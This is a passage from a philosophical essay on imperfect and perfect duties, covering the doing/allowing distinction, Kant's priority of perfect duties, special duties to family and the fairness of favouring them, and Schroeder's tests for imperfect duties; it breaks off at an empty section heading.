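This removes some of the disagreement between O'Neill and Ashford. O'Neill describes a right as something its holder can claim or waive, which suggests she means a right in the constraint sense. A starving person plausibly has no right of that kind to Ruth's money. Ashford could accept this and still say that starving people can hold others to account for leaving them starving.

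Some of the disagreement remains, because people can't fittingly resent Ruth for failing to do something she was free not to do. If she may choose between a thousand people in equal need, none of them can fittingly resent her merely for choosing someone else. O'Neill's point about missing duty-bearers therefore applies to resentment too. A poor person could instead resent Ruth for doing nothing for anyone, or for opposing the institutions that would give him someone to turn to. Distinguishing two senses of "owed" doesn't settle whether either would be a failure to give him his due.

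### The beggar at the station

Four hundred people walk past a man begging outside a railway station on a winter day. Any of them could easily afford to buy him a sandwich, but they all refuse, and he goes to bed hungry. Has anyone wronged him?

Mill and O'Neill would say that no passer-by has wronged the hungry man, since none of them owed a sandwich to him in particular. Some of the four hundred may have given generously elsewhere that week. Any who never help anyone have failed in a duty, but not one they owed to him. If a welfare office had the job of feeding him and sent him away that morning, it did wrong him. Collins would add that people who crossed the road to avoid thinking about him denied him the consideration they owed him.

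If four hundred people stood on a beach and watched a swimmer drown, she could resent them all, even though nobody had made any of them a lifeguard. Because a large number of possible helpers doesn't cancel her complaint, the number of passers-by can't explain the verdict in their case.

The number of people in need weakens the beggar's complaint. Someone who walks through the city every day may pass twenty beggars and read three appeals, and she can't respond to all of them. If she helps only some, the others can hardly resent her. But if the beggar were the only hungry person any of the four hundred was ever likely to meet, his position would be much closer to the swimmer's, and it would be hard to deny that they had wronged him.

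Time can have a similar effect. The woman who passes at eight in the morning can reasonably expect someone else to stop. The man who leaves the last train at midnight, when it is freezing and the beggar can no longer stand, knows that no one else is coming. He is the only person who can help, though no law has given him the task. If he walks on, the beggar has a complaint against him but had no such complaint against the woman. If any of the four hundred had taken the coins from his cup, at any hour, the beggar would have had a complaint against that person too.

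## Whether duties of non-interference come before duties to help

Most people would think worse of a passer-by who took the coins from the beggar's cup than of one who refused to buy him a sandwich. They might say that the duty not to steal is stricter, so breaking it needs a stronger justification. They might add that a passer-by can avoid stealing from any beggar in the city but cannot feed them all, and that not stealing requires almost no sacrifice.

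These are three separate claims about negative duties, and any of them could be true without the others. For instance, a duty can be strict even when it is expensive to fulfill. In an example from Lichtenberg's *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, James will lose 10,000 dollars if he does not kill his uncle, but nobody thinks this weakens his duty not to kill. If helping homeless people would cost Emma 10,000 dollars, however, most people would say that she has less of a duty to do it.

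### Killing one to save five

The usual argument that duties of non-interference are stricter than duties to help compares two cases with the same number of deaths. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagines a doctor who is about to give a dying patient the whole supply of a scarce drug. Five more patients arrive, each needing only a fifth of that dose to survive. Foot thinks the doctor should treat the five and let the first patient die. In the second case, the doctor can save several patients only by killing a man and making a serum from his body. Hardly anyone thinks the doctor may do this, even if there are again five patients to save.

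Foot explains the difference by asking which duties conflict. With the drug, the doctor has to choose between helping one person and helping five, so she should help the five. With the serum, she would have to injure one person to help others, and Foot holds that our duty to help people is generally weaker than our duty not to injure them.

A rival explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect even when they may not aim at it. The doctor who makes the serum needs the man to die, while the doctor who divides the drug would be delighted if the first patient recovered without it. Foot tests this explanation with a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom no one can move. The sixth patient's death would be only a side effect, yet making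 the gas still seems wrong. This is good evidence that the injury matters whether or not anyone intends it.

Elizabeth Anscombe replied that the doctor may just as well give the whole dose to the first patient, since none of the other five could say that the doctor owed it to him. Anscombe may be right, but her disagreement is about whom to help and doesn't affect the case of the serum.

Foot's conclusion is moderate. She thinks a parent may not commit murder to feed her starving children, although few positive duties are stricter than the duty to feed them. But she does not claim that injuring one person to help others is wrong no matter how many it would help. She also thinks there is something wrong with us for letting people starve abroad, though she thinks it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food.

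### Two bathtubs

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, deny that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases that James Rachels devised to support this view. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes to the bathroom to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Rachels thinks Jones behaves just as badly as Smith. He infers that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that ordinary killings are worse only because of other factors.

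Warren Quinn replied that Rachels compares how bad the two acts are when nothing justifies them, but should compare how much it takes to justify each. We have a stronger right to keep ordinary citizens out of our homes than to keep the police out, because the police can more easily have a good enough reason to enter. Yet a break-in by the police without such a reason is, if anything, worse than one by a burglar. Similarly, Smith and Jones may be equally wicked even if killing needs a much stronger justification than letting die.

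Kamm, in *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, proposes measuring a duty's strictness directly, by how much danger a person must accept to fulfill it. Suppose a driver will run someone over if she takes the easy road, and the only other road is very dangerous. She may be obligated to take the dangerous road. But if a dying man needed her help at the end of that road, she could refuse to go. The danger to her and the life at stake can be equal in the two cases, so this comparison is better evidence than a comparison of two villains.

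Kamm also denies that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith if that were the only way to save the child he had pushed under, but not to kill Jones. This argument is less secure, because someone who sees no moral difference between the two men may also reject her judgment about killing them.

A strict duty can still be overridden. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Many philosophers think the bystander may turn it, even though she would be killing one person rather than letting five die. Thomson later decided they were wrong. Kamm changes the case to put five people on each track. If killing were no worse than letting die, it would not matter whether the bystander turned the trolley, but clearly she must leave it alone.

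### Keeping every negative duty at once

A person cannot always keep all her negative duties at once. In another of Foot's examples, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between a track with five workers on it and a track with one. He has a duty not to kill any of them, but he cannot keep that duty to all of them. Keeping a negative duty also sometimes requires action. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes someone whose brakes have failed and who has to cling to a tree to stop her vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian.

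These cases are rare, and both involve people who are already in charge of something dangerous. Someone who has not yet put anyone at risk can still normally keep all the classic negative duties at once. It doesn't follow that a society can protect people from harm just as easily.

The American philosopher Henry Shue made this point in *Basic Rights* (1980). He argues that every basic right brings three duties: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from being deprived of it by others, and to aid those who have lost it. This differs from the common view that a right to physical security requires others only to leave us alone, while a right to subsistence requires them to provide things. The table applies the three duties to Ruth's safety on the street and to a farmer's ability to feed her family.

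| | Ruth's security | The farmer's subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid depriving | Do not attack Ruth | Do not seize the farmer's land |
| Protect | Police the streets and run courts | Stop others from seizing the land |
| Aid | Treat Ruth's injuries after an attack | Provide food if she loses the land |

Ruth's security depends on all three duties, and somebody has to pay for the police and the hospital. So a person who accepts a right to security cannot reject a right to subsistence merely because it requires positive action. But the duty to avoid depriving people is still a negative duty, and Shue's argument gives no reason to think it less strict than the other two. His argument shows that we cannot sort rights into negative and positive ones, though we can still sort duties that way.

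### Harm in the shopping basket

Lichtenberg argues that even the duty not to harm people has become demanding. When Ruth drives to work, she adds a little to climate change, which will hurt poor people most. Workers in a sweatshop may have sewn her shirt, and the trade in a mineral in her phone may fund a war in the Congo. Lichtenberg calls these "New Harms". To avoid them, Ruth would have to find out where everything she buys comes from, look for alternatives and change habits she hardly notices. This could intrude on her life at least as much as giving to charity.

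The problem is not entirely new. In the early 1790s, more than 300,000 people in England boycotted sugar to try to end the slave trade. But Lichtenberg thinks such harms now exist on an unprecedented scale.

Someone might object that Ruth's purchases make no difference on their own. Giving 100 dollars to Oxfam will probably help someone, while spending 100 dollars less on sweatshop clothes may not improve any worker's life. Lichtenberg admits that giving is probably more effective, though she thinks small contributions to a large harm may have small effects and that others may copy Ruth. If effectiveness were all that mattered, Ruth would have more reason to help than to stop contributing to harm, which reverses the usual order of priority.

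Lichtenberg answers that effectiveness is not all that matters. Ruth acts unfairly when she uses energy at a rate that would be disastrous if everyone did the same. Exploiting workers is wrong in itself, so Ruth also has a reason not to take part in it, whatever other shoppers do.

The appeal to fairness explains why Ruth should do her share to avoid a joint harm, but this duty is not much like the duty not to kill. Ruth could drive less, fly less or turn down the heating, and it is hard to say exactly how much is enough. So this negative duty leaves her latitude, as charity does. Foot's serum case also gives us no reason to think that buying the wrong shirt is worse than failing to save a life.

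Lichtenberg concludes that the cost to the agent should count in the same way for both kinds of duty, or for neither. That is difficult to reconcile with James, whose 10,000 dollars do nothing to weaken his duty to his uncle. She replies that murder is a misleading example and that the law of accidents is a better model. Under a rule that the American judge Learned Hand devised, someone who causes an accident is liable only if the burden of preventing it, *B*, was less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times its gravity, *L*:

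*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a loose railing has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an injury that does $500,000 of harm. The expected harm is $500, so the owner should fix the railing if the repair costs $100 but is not liable for leaving it loose if the repair would cost $2,000. This suggests that cost matters a good deal when people create small risks or add a little to a harm that many others cause. It matters far less when someone kills a person on purpose.

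### Does the world economy harm the poor?

Thomas Pogge makes a more ambitious argument about negative duties. According to Lichtenberg, he treats human rights as imposing only negative duties so that as many people as possible can accept his case. Someone who denies that we must help strangers will still agree that we must not harm them. Pogge's argument has roughly these steps.

1. The governments of rich countries design and uphold the main rules of trade, lending and ownership between states.
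2. These rules foreseeably leave many people in severe poverty.
3. Different rules, which those governments could adopt, would leave far fewer people in poverty.
4. People who uphold such rules when they could change them harm those whom the rules keep poor.
5. The citizens of rich countries share responsibility for what their governments do in their name.
6. So they have a negative duty to stop, which they can keep only by working for reform or by making up for their part in the harm.

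Suppose a general seizes power in a country with a lot of oil. Other states treat him as entitled to sell it, so he can spend the proceeds on his army while the population goes hungry. Lichtenberg cites Leif Wenar's argument that shoppers in rich countries may be buying stolen goods when they buy petrol, cosmetics or laptops. If Wenar is right, part of what Ruth pays for petrol goes to a man who had no right to sell the oil, and the hunger in his country is not simply a misfortune that she has failed to relieve.

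Critics object to the causal claim in the second step. Two countries can trade under the same rules and fare very differently, which suggests that a poor country's own government and institutions explain much of its poverty. Pogge can answer that bad government and bad international rules often combine to cause poverty. The general chose to seize power, but foreign buyers gave him an incentive to do so and help to keep him there.

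Harm is harder to define, because whether someone is worse off depends on what we compare her situation with. Imagine that a farmer earned 1 dollar a day before her country opened its markets, earns 2 dollars now, and would earn 4 under fairer rules. She is a dollar a day better off than she was, but 2 dollars worse off than she would be under the fairer rules. Pogge needs the second comparison, but a critic will say that a government that fails to introduce the fairer rules is only failing to benefit her. For long historical processes, we may not even know what would otherwise have happened. As Lichtenberg points out, we do not know where people would be now without colonialism, because we do not know what would have taken its place.

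Pogge has a fair reply to part of this. A slaveholder who feeds his slaves better than they ate before he bought them still harms them, because the right comparison is with how he ought to treat them. This works for rules that treat people unjustly, such as one that lets a thief sell oil that belongs to them. It does not show that a rule harms poor people whenever another rule would have left them richer. Pogge's argument is therefore convincing about some poverty, but saying how much would take detailed evidence.

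Where it succeeds, Ruth's negative duty requires her to act. She cannot reform a system of trade by sitting at home.

### Kant on conflicts between duties

If Ruth has only 500 dollars, she may have to choose between repaying Mary and helping a friend in distress who once helped her. Kant says that her grounds of obligation conflict in such a case, but that her duties cannot. A ground of obligation is a moral reason that may or may not be sufficient to give her a duty. He thinks a duty is something that a person necessarily has to do, and she cannot necessarily have to do each of two incompatible things. Ruth has a reason to repay Mary and a reason to help her friend, but only the stronger one gives her a duty.

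This sounds like the view of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that we have to weigh such reasons in each situation and that no type of reason always overrides the others. But Salam quotes lecture notes in which Kant discusses a case very like Ruth's and says that the debt binds absolutely, even if the creditor is rich and would not suffer from waiting. Salam concludes that Kant changed his vocabulary but not his view that a reason belonging to a perfect duty always overrides one belonging to an imperfect duty.

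Kant shows some signs of doubt. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes a man who has been bitten by a mad dog and kills himself so that he will not harm others when he goes mad. Kant asks whether the man did wrong but does not answer. Still, this unanswered question is weaker evidence than his several explicit statements.

Kant thought that perfect duties could demand great sacrifices. Van Ackeren and Sticker (2014), in *Kant and Moral Demandingness*, point to his example of a man holding money for an owner who has died. The man's family is in great need, and the heirs are rich, wasteful and unaware that the money exists. Kant says that the man must hand it over to them. In another example, a tyrant will hang a man unless he gives false testimony, and Kant says that he must refuse. Van Ackeren and Sticker conclude that a single perfect duty can require a person to sacrifice everything,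 however little good this does.

### The murderer at the door

Kant's best-known example came from a critic, the French-Swiss writer Benjamin Constant. Your friend is hiding in your house from a murderer, who knocks and asks whether your friend is there. You cannot avoid answering yes or no. In his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, Kant says you may not lie.

Kant argues that lying might go wrong. If you truthfully tell the murderer that your friend is inside, your friend may already have slipped out, and the murderer will not find him. If you lie and say your friend is not there, the murderer may leave, meet him in the street and kill him. Kant says you would then be responsible for the death, even in court, although you could not have foreseen it.

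This is a poor argument because it makes the liar responsible for a death she had no reason to expect, and the truthful person blameless for one she had every reason to expect. That would make sense only if the lie were already a serious wrong, which is what Constant disputed. Van Ackeren and Sticker note that the essay is about whether there is a legal right to lie, but Kant's commitment to the priority of perfect duties implies the same answer to the ethical question.

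Foot's argument does not support Kant here. Even if it is wrong to kill one person to save five, it doesn't follow that it is wrong to lie to a murderer to save one. A lie takes very little from him, and he wants the truth only so that he can kill someone.

Korsgaard tries to make Kant's rule less objectionable by treating it as part of an ideal for relations between people, which needs special principles for dealing with evil. Salam objects that this would make Kant's ethics irrelevant in the situations where we need it most. He prefers to ask whether Kant was entitled to say that perfect duties always take priority over imperfect ones.

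### Do perfect duties always win?

Salam argues that nothing in Kant's ways of drawing the distinction supports this claim. Charity usually leaves some latitude, so Ruth can repay Mary today and help at the shelter tomorrow. She repays Mary first because that lets her do both, not because the debt is more important. If repaying Mary ruled out every way of helping, Ruth could not use this latitude to decide which duty to give up. For the same reason, she could not decide by noting that one duty prescribes an act and the other an end.

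Kant's remarks about exceptions come closer to showing that a person must always put perfect duties before imperfect ones. If she may limit an imperfect duty only for the sake of another duty, then perhaps she may always put a perfect duty first, but it doesn't follow that she must.

Timmermann defends Kant by pointing out that if no one can conceive of a maxim as a universal law, no one can will it as one either, so it fails both parts of the test. Salam answers that a man with two bullets through his heart is no more dead than a man with one. The test identifies which maxims to reject but doesn't rank how wrong they are.

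He also rejects the argument that legal duties must come first. Suppose someone can repay a rich man one penny or give a million pounds to the poor, but not both. The law requires only the repayment, but it would be absurd to say that she must make it and let the poor go without.

These objections refute the claim that perfect duties always take priority, and the penny example alone would be enough. Salam defends a weaker claim, that perfect duties sometimes take priority and that otherwise we may choose. He thinks an imperfect duty can become as demanding as a perfect one, and that the two then have equal weight. The conditions for this depend on how one distinguishes the two kinds of duty. The table applies three versions of the distinction to the murderer and to a lie that would spare a colleague an hour of hard work.

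| What makes the duties equal | Lying to the murderer | Lying to spare the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Helping someone else later is no substitute | Permissible | Normally wrong |
| The person has not yet helped enough people | Depends on her past | Depends on her past |
| The help preserves a life rather than improving it | Permissible | Wrong |

Salam combines the three criteria by saying that we must keep the perfect duty if any of them requires it. A nurse who has spent thirty years saving lives may already have helped enough people. She would then have to tell the murderer the truth, while her selfish neighbour could lie to him, which is a strange result. Salam had earlier rejected the argument for considering whether someone has already helped enough, and he would have done better to leave that criterion out.

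It is also doubtful that the duties are ever equal in the way Salam needs. When someone's life is in danger, the duty to help may leave no more latitude than the duty not to lie, but that does not show that they matter equally. Salam himself insists that we cannot judge how important a duty is by its latitude alone. And if the two duties were equally important, a second friend hiding in the cellar should make the duty to help outweigh the duty not to lie, so that you would have to lie, but under Salam's rule you never have to.

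The same difficulty arises with the penny. Salam says that the debtor ought to give the million pounds to the poor, or at least that she may. If she only may, his weaker claim survives, but then she may also repay the penny and leave the poor with nothing, which is very hard to believe. If she ought to give the million, an imperfect duty sometimes defeats a perfect one.

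## Positive duties owed to particular people

It would be absurd to repay a rich man a penny you owe him if that meant withholding a million pounds from the poor, but a debt or promise may still hold when the difference is smaller. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one man would do him 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would let you do 1,001 units of good for someone to whom you have promised nothing, with all other consequences equal. Ross thought you should keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

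According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people agree with Ross that you should keep a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good. They would also help a friend rather than do an equal amount of good for a stranger. A consequentialist can point out that broken promises damage trust, but Ross already includes that damage when he compares the good each choice would do. If he is right, having made a promise matters in itself.

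### Promises, debts, roles and gratitude

In *Families, Nations and Strangers*, Scheffler (1994) lists four sources of duties that we have only to particular people: promises and contracts, wrongs we have done them, benefits they have given us, and the groups and relationships we share with them. He calls duties from the last source "associative duties". The table adds loans and professional roles.

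| Source | Who can claim performance? | Who can release the person bound? | How exact is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise or contract | The person who received the promise | That person | As exact as its terms |
| Loan | The lender | The lender | Fixes the sum and usually the date |
| Repair of a wrong | The victim | The victim | Exact for a broken window, vague for an insult |
| Parenthood | The child, often through other people | Not the child, though adoption can pass on the care | Fixes a minimum and leaves the rest open |
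| Professional role | The people it serves | They can decline help, and an employer can reassign the work | Varies with the job |
| Gratitude | Disputed | The benefactor can decline a return | Hardly exact at all |

Even a promise can leave some choice about how to keep it. If Ruth promises to help Mary in her garden one weekend this summer, Mary can complain if September comes and Ruth has done nothing. But Ruth may choose the weekend, and perhaps whether to dig or prune. Her duty is perfect in the sense that Mary has a right to the help, but it is also imperfect in the sense that Ruth can decide some of the details.

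Parents have still more latitude, but they are harder to release from their duty. Mary can cancel Ruth's debt, and then nobody owes Mary anything. A six-year-old boy cannot release his mother from feeding him by saying he doesn't need her. If she gives him up for adoption, someone else takes over his care.

Some professional duties leave little choice. Cullity notes in *Beneficence* that a nurse is not free to choose which of her patients to look after, although beneficence usually lets people choose whom to help. He explains that people who present themselves as members of a profession offer to serve some part of others' welfare, which entitles those others to expect conscientious help. Other roles leave more choice, as in O'Neill's example of the teacher with too many struggling pupils.

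Gratitude is the least exact of these duties, and it is especially puzzling between children and parents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* raises the question of why children would owe anything for food and shelter that their parents had to provide and that the children never asked for. Simon Keller, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, thinks the duty rests on goods that parents and grown children can get only from each other, rather than on debt or gratitude. A volunteer could drive Ruth's father to the doctor, but could not give him his daughter's company. Keller's account explains why her visits matter but doesn't specify how often she must visit.

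### Three explanations

Voluntarists hold that people acquire special duties only through voluntary acts, such as making a promise, entering a relationship or accepting its benefits. They think it unreasonable for someone to be bound to make sacrifices she never agreed to. Their view fits promises well, but it fits duties to parents and siblings less well, because people don't choose those relationships.

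Scheffler's own later explanation starts from the value of relationships. The argument has three steps.

1. We have good reason to value some of our relationships for their own sake.
2. Valuing a relationship in this way includes seeing it as a source of special responsibilities to the other person.
3. So we have good reason to see ourselves as having these responsibilities.

The argument doesn't require anyone to have chosen the relationship, but it doesn't cover every relationship that people value. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, cite Scheffler's case of a wife who believes she must honour her relationship with an abusive husband. She values the marriage but has no good reason to.

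The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Scheffler's argument creates too many duties. Suppose some neighbours start a reading group and declare that everyone on the west side of town is a member. A well-read woman who lives there might have good reason to value belonging to it, but she does nothing wrong by staying at home. Scheffler could answer that being declared a member of a group is not a relationship. He would then need to explain what a relationship is, and whether citizens of a large country, most of whom will never meet, have one with each other.

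Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, proposes that special duties are a way of dividing up general ones. Everyone has duties to people at large, and some of these are fulfilled better if particular people are responsible for them. Goodin calls special duties "distributed general duties" and says that all their moral force comes from general duties. General duties can therefore override them, at least at the margins or in exceptional circumstances.

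Contracts are hard for this view to explain. While describing a rival theory, Goodin remarks that he had no duty, strong or weak, to let a certain man live in a room in his house until they signed a lease. There seems to be no general duty to house this man that the lease could assign to Goodin. He could appeal to a general duty to support the useful practice of making agreements. But then it is hard to explain why one should keep the promise in Ross's example, where breaking it would do slightly more good even after counting any damage to the practice.

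### A child nobody planned

Suppose Dan's contraception fails and he becomes a father. He never agreed to have a child and does not want one. Does he have a duty to his daughter?

A strict voluntarist has to say that Dan has no parental duty to his daughter. A less strict one might say that he accepted the duty by having sex, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this comes close to saying he has the duty because he caused the child to exist. David Archard defends that causal view, and distinguishes a duty to ensure that someone acts as the child's parent from a duty to be that parent oneself. On his account, Dan must ensure that his daughter is well cared for, but he may arrange for adoptive parents to do it. The causal view needs some limit, since otherwise the landlord who rented Dan his flat could also have parental duties for having contributed to the child's existence.

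Scheffler's argument is weaker on the day the girl is born, because Dan has hardly any relationship with her yet. One could say that biological parenthood is itself a relationship he has reason to value, but anyone who doubts that he has a duty will probably doubt this too. The argument is much stronger when she is six and he has brought her up, because something would then be lost if he passed her on to a competent stranger.

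Goodin's view has the opposite strengths. A newborn needs someone in particular to look after her, and parents are usually there and willing. If Dan is unfit, the community can give the job to someone else. But suppose that when Dan's daughter is six, a richer, more patient couple next door would raise her slightly better than he would. If his duty were only an efficient assignment, this would be a reason to reassign it, but most people think his bond with his daughter counts against moving her.

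### A lifeguard

A lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble has to go in herself and may not leave the rescue to the fifty other people on the beach.

Voluntarism explains why the duty is the lifeguard's, since she took the job. But she signed her contract with the council, so it is not obvious why she would wrong the swimmer by staying in her chair. Cullity's point about professionals explains why she would. By sitting there in uniform, she lets swimmers know they can count on her, and some swim out further because of it.

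Scheffler's argument is a poor explanation of the lifeguard's duty. She may never have spoken to the swimmer, and it would be strange to say that she must save him because she values their relationship. Goodin's theory explains the duty well. Everyone on the beach has a general duty to save a drowning person, but fifty rescuers would get in each other's way or wait for someone else to move, so it works better to train one person and give her the task. The theory also explains why the others keep some responsibility. If the lifeguard faints, a strong swimmer on the sand has to help.

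No single explanation works for every case. Scheffler himself doubted that all associative duties could be reduced to one other kind of duty, because the relationships that people think create them are so varied. It seems best to accept several grounds: the undertaking for duties to keep promises, assignment for lifeguards' duties and duties to newborn babies, and the value of the relationship for duties to friends and to family members who have shared a life. Dan may have a duty by assignment before he has one based on the value of a relationship.

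### What is left for strangers

On the common view that Scheffler describes, you have a stronger duty to help your brother than to help a stranger. You must make greater sacrifices for him, and if you can help only one of them, you may have to choose your brother even when the stranger's need is more urgent. More controversially, you may be allowed to infringe someone's property rights to help your brother when you could not do so for a stranger. Negative duties may also be stronger within families. If you are steering a runaway trolley and must hit either your brother or a stranger, many people think you should spare your brother.

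This priority disadvantages other people, and Scheffler calls the complaint on their behalf the distributive objection. If Ann, Ben and Carol have no ties to one another, each owes the other two the same. Suppose Ann and Ben then join a group whose members owe each other special help. Each must now put the other before Carol, but Carol, who has no group, still owes them both as much as before.

Ann and Ben already enjoy belonging to the group, and now they also have stronger claims to help. If they are rich and Carol is poor, the arrangement looks worse. Carol starting a group with other poor people would not solve the problem, because the rich would still be helping each other.

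Defenders of special duties can reply that the two advantages are inseparable, because friendship is among the best things in life and people cannot have it without committing themselves to put their friends first in some ways. Scheffler answers that people often favour their friends out of love, with no need for a duty. He adds that even if Ann's interest in friendship permits her to favour Ben, that doesn't show that she is required to do so when Carol will lose by it.

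Another reply is that Ann owes Carol no less than before but owes Ben more. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Ann also bears the burden of helping Ben, so members may be no better off on balance. This reply works only if Ann can meet both duties. Suppose she has $6,000 to spare, owes strangers $5,000 and now also owes Ben $3,000. She is $2,000 short. If Ben comes first, strangers get $3,000, even though she still owes them $5,000.

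Abizadeh and Gilabert deny that special duties conflict with the equal worth of persons. They argue that relationships are valuable because they are part of a good human life, which matters equally for everyone, and that they create duties only within moral limits. They think the conflict is between particular duties that all come from a concern for people as equals. This makes special duties look less like favouritism, but it doesn't settle what Ann should do with the 6,000 dollars.

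Scheffler leaves the conflict unresolved, but he says the objection captures something true, since helping the people we love can be a luxury as well as a burden. This suggests a limit on what our duties to them can justify. Dan's daughter has a claim to food, schooling and a good deal of his time, and these may come before a stranger's greater need, but she has no claim to a pony. If Dan buys her one with money he was free to spend on strangers, he can't defend the choice by citing his duty as a father. Kant's remark that love for one's parents may limit love for one's neighbour should likewise apply only to what one's parents have a claim to.

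### How people judge someone who helps a stranger first

When Peter Singer's mother had Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than he could justify by his own arguments for helping strangers. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, begin with this case and ask how people would have judged him if he had kept giving the money to strangers.

The researchers ran five experiments with a total of 1,399 American adults, not counting those who failed memory or attention checks. Participants read short stories and rated how good the main character was. In some versions of one story, John helps someone move into a flat down the hall, either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In others, both are moving in and he helps only one of them. From the third experiment on, some versions have him help nobody and play video games instead. The researchers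 chose distant relatives so that closeness and past favours would not explain the results.

| What the character did | The stranger | The relative | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the only person in need (experiment 1) | 6.27 | 6.07 | 1 to 7 |
| Helped this person instead of the other (experiment 1) | 4.91 | 5.35 | 1 to 7 |
| Refused to help the only person in need (experiment 4) | 4.80 | 4.28 | 1 to 9 |
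| Helped this person instead of the other, in an impartial role (experiment 5) | 4.65 | 4.30 | 1 to 7 |

People thus thought slightly better of John for helping a stranger when no one else needed him, but worse of him for helping the stranger instead of his cousin. The first difference is less reliable, because it appeared in the ordinary stories of the last three experiments only when McManus and colleagues pooled their data. The second difference appeared in all five experiments. In the fourth, participants also said that ignoring a relative violated an obligation more than ignoring a stranger did.

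The last row of the table comes from stories about roles such as a professor's. In one, two students ask a professor to meet them on their day off, and one of the students is her cousin's daughter. Participants preferred the professor who helped the stranger, so people do not always put family first, presumably because a professor has duties to all her students.

Participants also did not condemn John for choosing the stranger. They rated him 4.91, above the scale's midpoint of 4, which meant neither good nor bad. In the fourth experiment, characters who helped a stranger instead of a relative scored 5.80, compared with 4.28 for those who just ignored a relative.

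These results are good evidence that many Americans recognise special duties even to relatives they hardly know. They are less informative about the distributive objection. Carrying furniture is a small favour, and the cousin needs it as much as the stranger does. People who think John should help his cousin move in might still think he should feed a starving stranger first. The experiments also did not cover friends or include participants from other countries. And a widespread belief in special duties could be mistaken.

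### When a stranger asks

Asking for help can also set a stranger apart from the other people someone might help. In *How Requests Create Reasons*, Mossé gives the example of someone lost in the subway. You don't have to help every lost passenger, so if you see one frowning at a map, you may decide to help the next one instead. But if she asks you for directions, you need a reason not to help her now.

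On Mossé's account, a request creates a reason under three conditions.

1. The person asked already has an imperfect duty to do things of this kind, and the duty exists partly for the sake of people like the one asking.
2. Treating the request as a reason would help the person asked to carry out that duty.
3. It would also give the one asking some control over when she depends on others.

The second condition matters because latitude makes it easy to put off helping. Someone who always plans to help the next person may never help anyone. A request specifies whom to help and when, which leaves less latitude. You can still refuse if you are hurrying to catch a train, but the possibility of helping someone else another day is no longer enough to justify refusing.

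The first condition explains why some requests give you no reason to act. If a stranger asks you to commit murder, you acquire no reason to do it, because no duty covers murder. If she asks you to devote your career to humanitarian work, she asks for more than the duty of mutual aid requires. Friends can ask for more than strangers can because we have more demanding duties to them. A swimmer who asks a lifeguard to save his friend is demanding something she already has to do, so he is not making a request in this sense.

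Mossé argues that a request does more than inform you that the passenger is lost and would welcome help, because a mere reminder of the duty to help would leave you as free to postpone it as before. This shows that it would be useful if requests created reasons, but not that they do. Mossé therefore adds that people already have a convention of treating requests as reasons, and that the convention is justified by its usefulness. This is plausible for directions in the subway, where nearly everyone accepts the convention.

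Requests can also make the distribution of help unfair. Mossé mentions children who nearly always ask their mother rather than their father for help, and students who more often turn to women teachers for emotional support. These requests give the mother and the teachers more reasons to help than other people have, which is part of the unfairness. People who ask often may also get more than their share, although Mossé thinks excessive requests can lose their force.

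A justified policy can also keep a request from giving someone a reason to help. If Ruth has worked out which charities do the most good and gives to them every month, a collector outside the supermarket gives her no new reason to donate. If she has no such policy, the man begging at the station gives her a reason to help him when he asks, and she would need a reason to refuse. A hungry farmer abroad cannot ask her in person. The appeal she read on Monday evening asked on behalf of people like him, but Mossé's account covers only requests that people make for themselves.

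## What an imperfect duty requires

If Ruth gives to a good charity every month, she can turn down the collector outside the supermarket, but only if she gives enough to fulfil her duty of charity. Schroeder finds it hard to see how a duty could let her decide how much is enough.

### The puzzle

Schroeder poses a dilemma: if Ruth may always give less, she has no duty, and if she must give some minimum sum, she can choose the amount only above it. The second half assumes that a duty has an exact boundary. Schroeder defends this by comparing duties with necessary truths. A proposition cannot be partly necessary, and he thinks that an action likewise either is or isn't required. But a strict requirement can still have vague content. A landlord who must keep a flat warm in winter breaks her duty at 5 degrees and fulfils it at 21, and there may be no exact temperature at which the breach ends.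 Similarly, one dollar could be clearly too little for Ruth to give and 10,000 dollars clearly enough, with no exact sum at which her duty stops.

This is a good reply to the claim about exactness, but it doesn't give Ruth any latitude. Being unsure whether 800 dollars is enough is different from being free to choose between 800 and 1,000.

### Three tests

Schroeder proposes three tests that any account of imperfect duties should pass. An account passes the specification test if it states precisely what a person must do.

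The latitude test compares two cases. In the rescue case, Ruth passes a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save him at the cost of a 250-dollar suit. In the aid case, she can give one starving person abroad lasting relief by sending Oxfam 250 dollars. People who believe in imperfect duties generally think she must save the child but need not send Oxfam every spare 250 dollars. An account passes the test if it makes the duty in the aid case less demanding in some respect and leaves her some discretion. Schroeder does not think this intuition is obviously correct, so someone who saw no moral difference between the cases could reasonably reject the test.

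To pass the imperfection test, an account must distinguish imperfect duties from perfect ones in a way that explains why a person can often do more than an imperfect duty requires, and why the extra often has moral value.

Schroeder's example of a fixed gift to Oxfam showed that definitions in terms of rights fail the latitude test. Definitions in terms of enforcement fail it for the same reason.

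### Either-or duties

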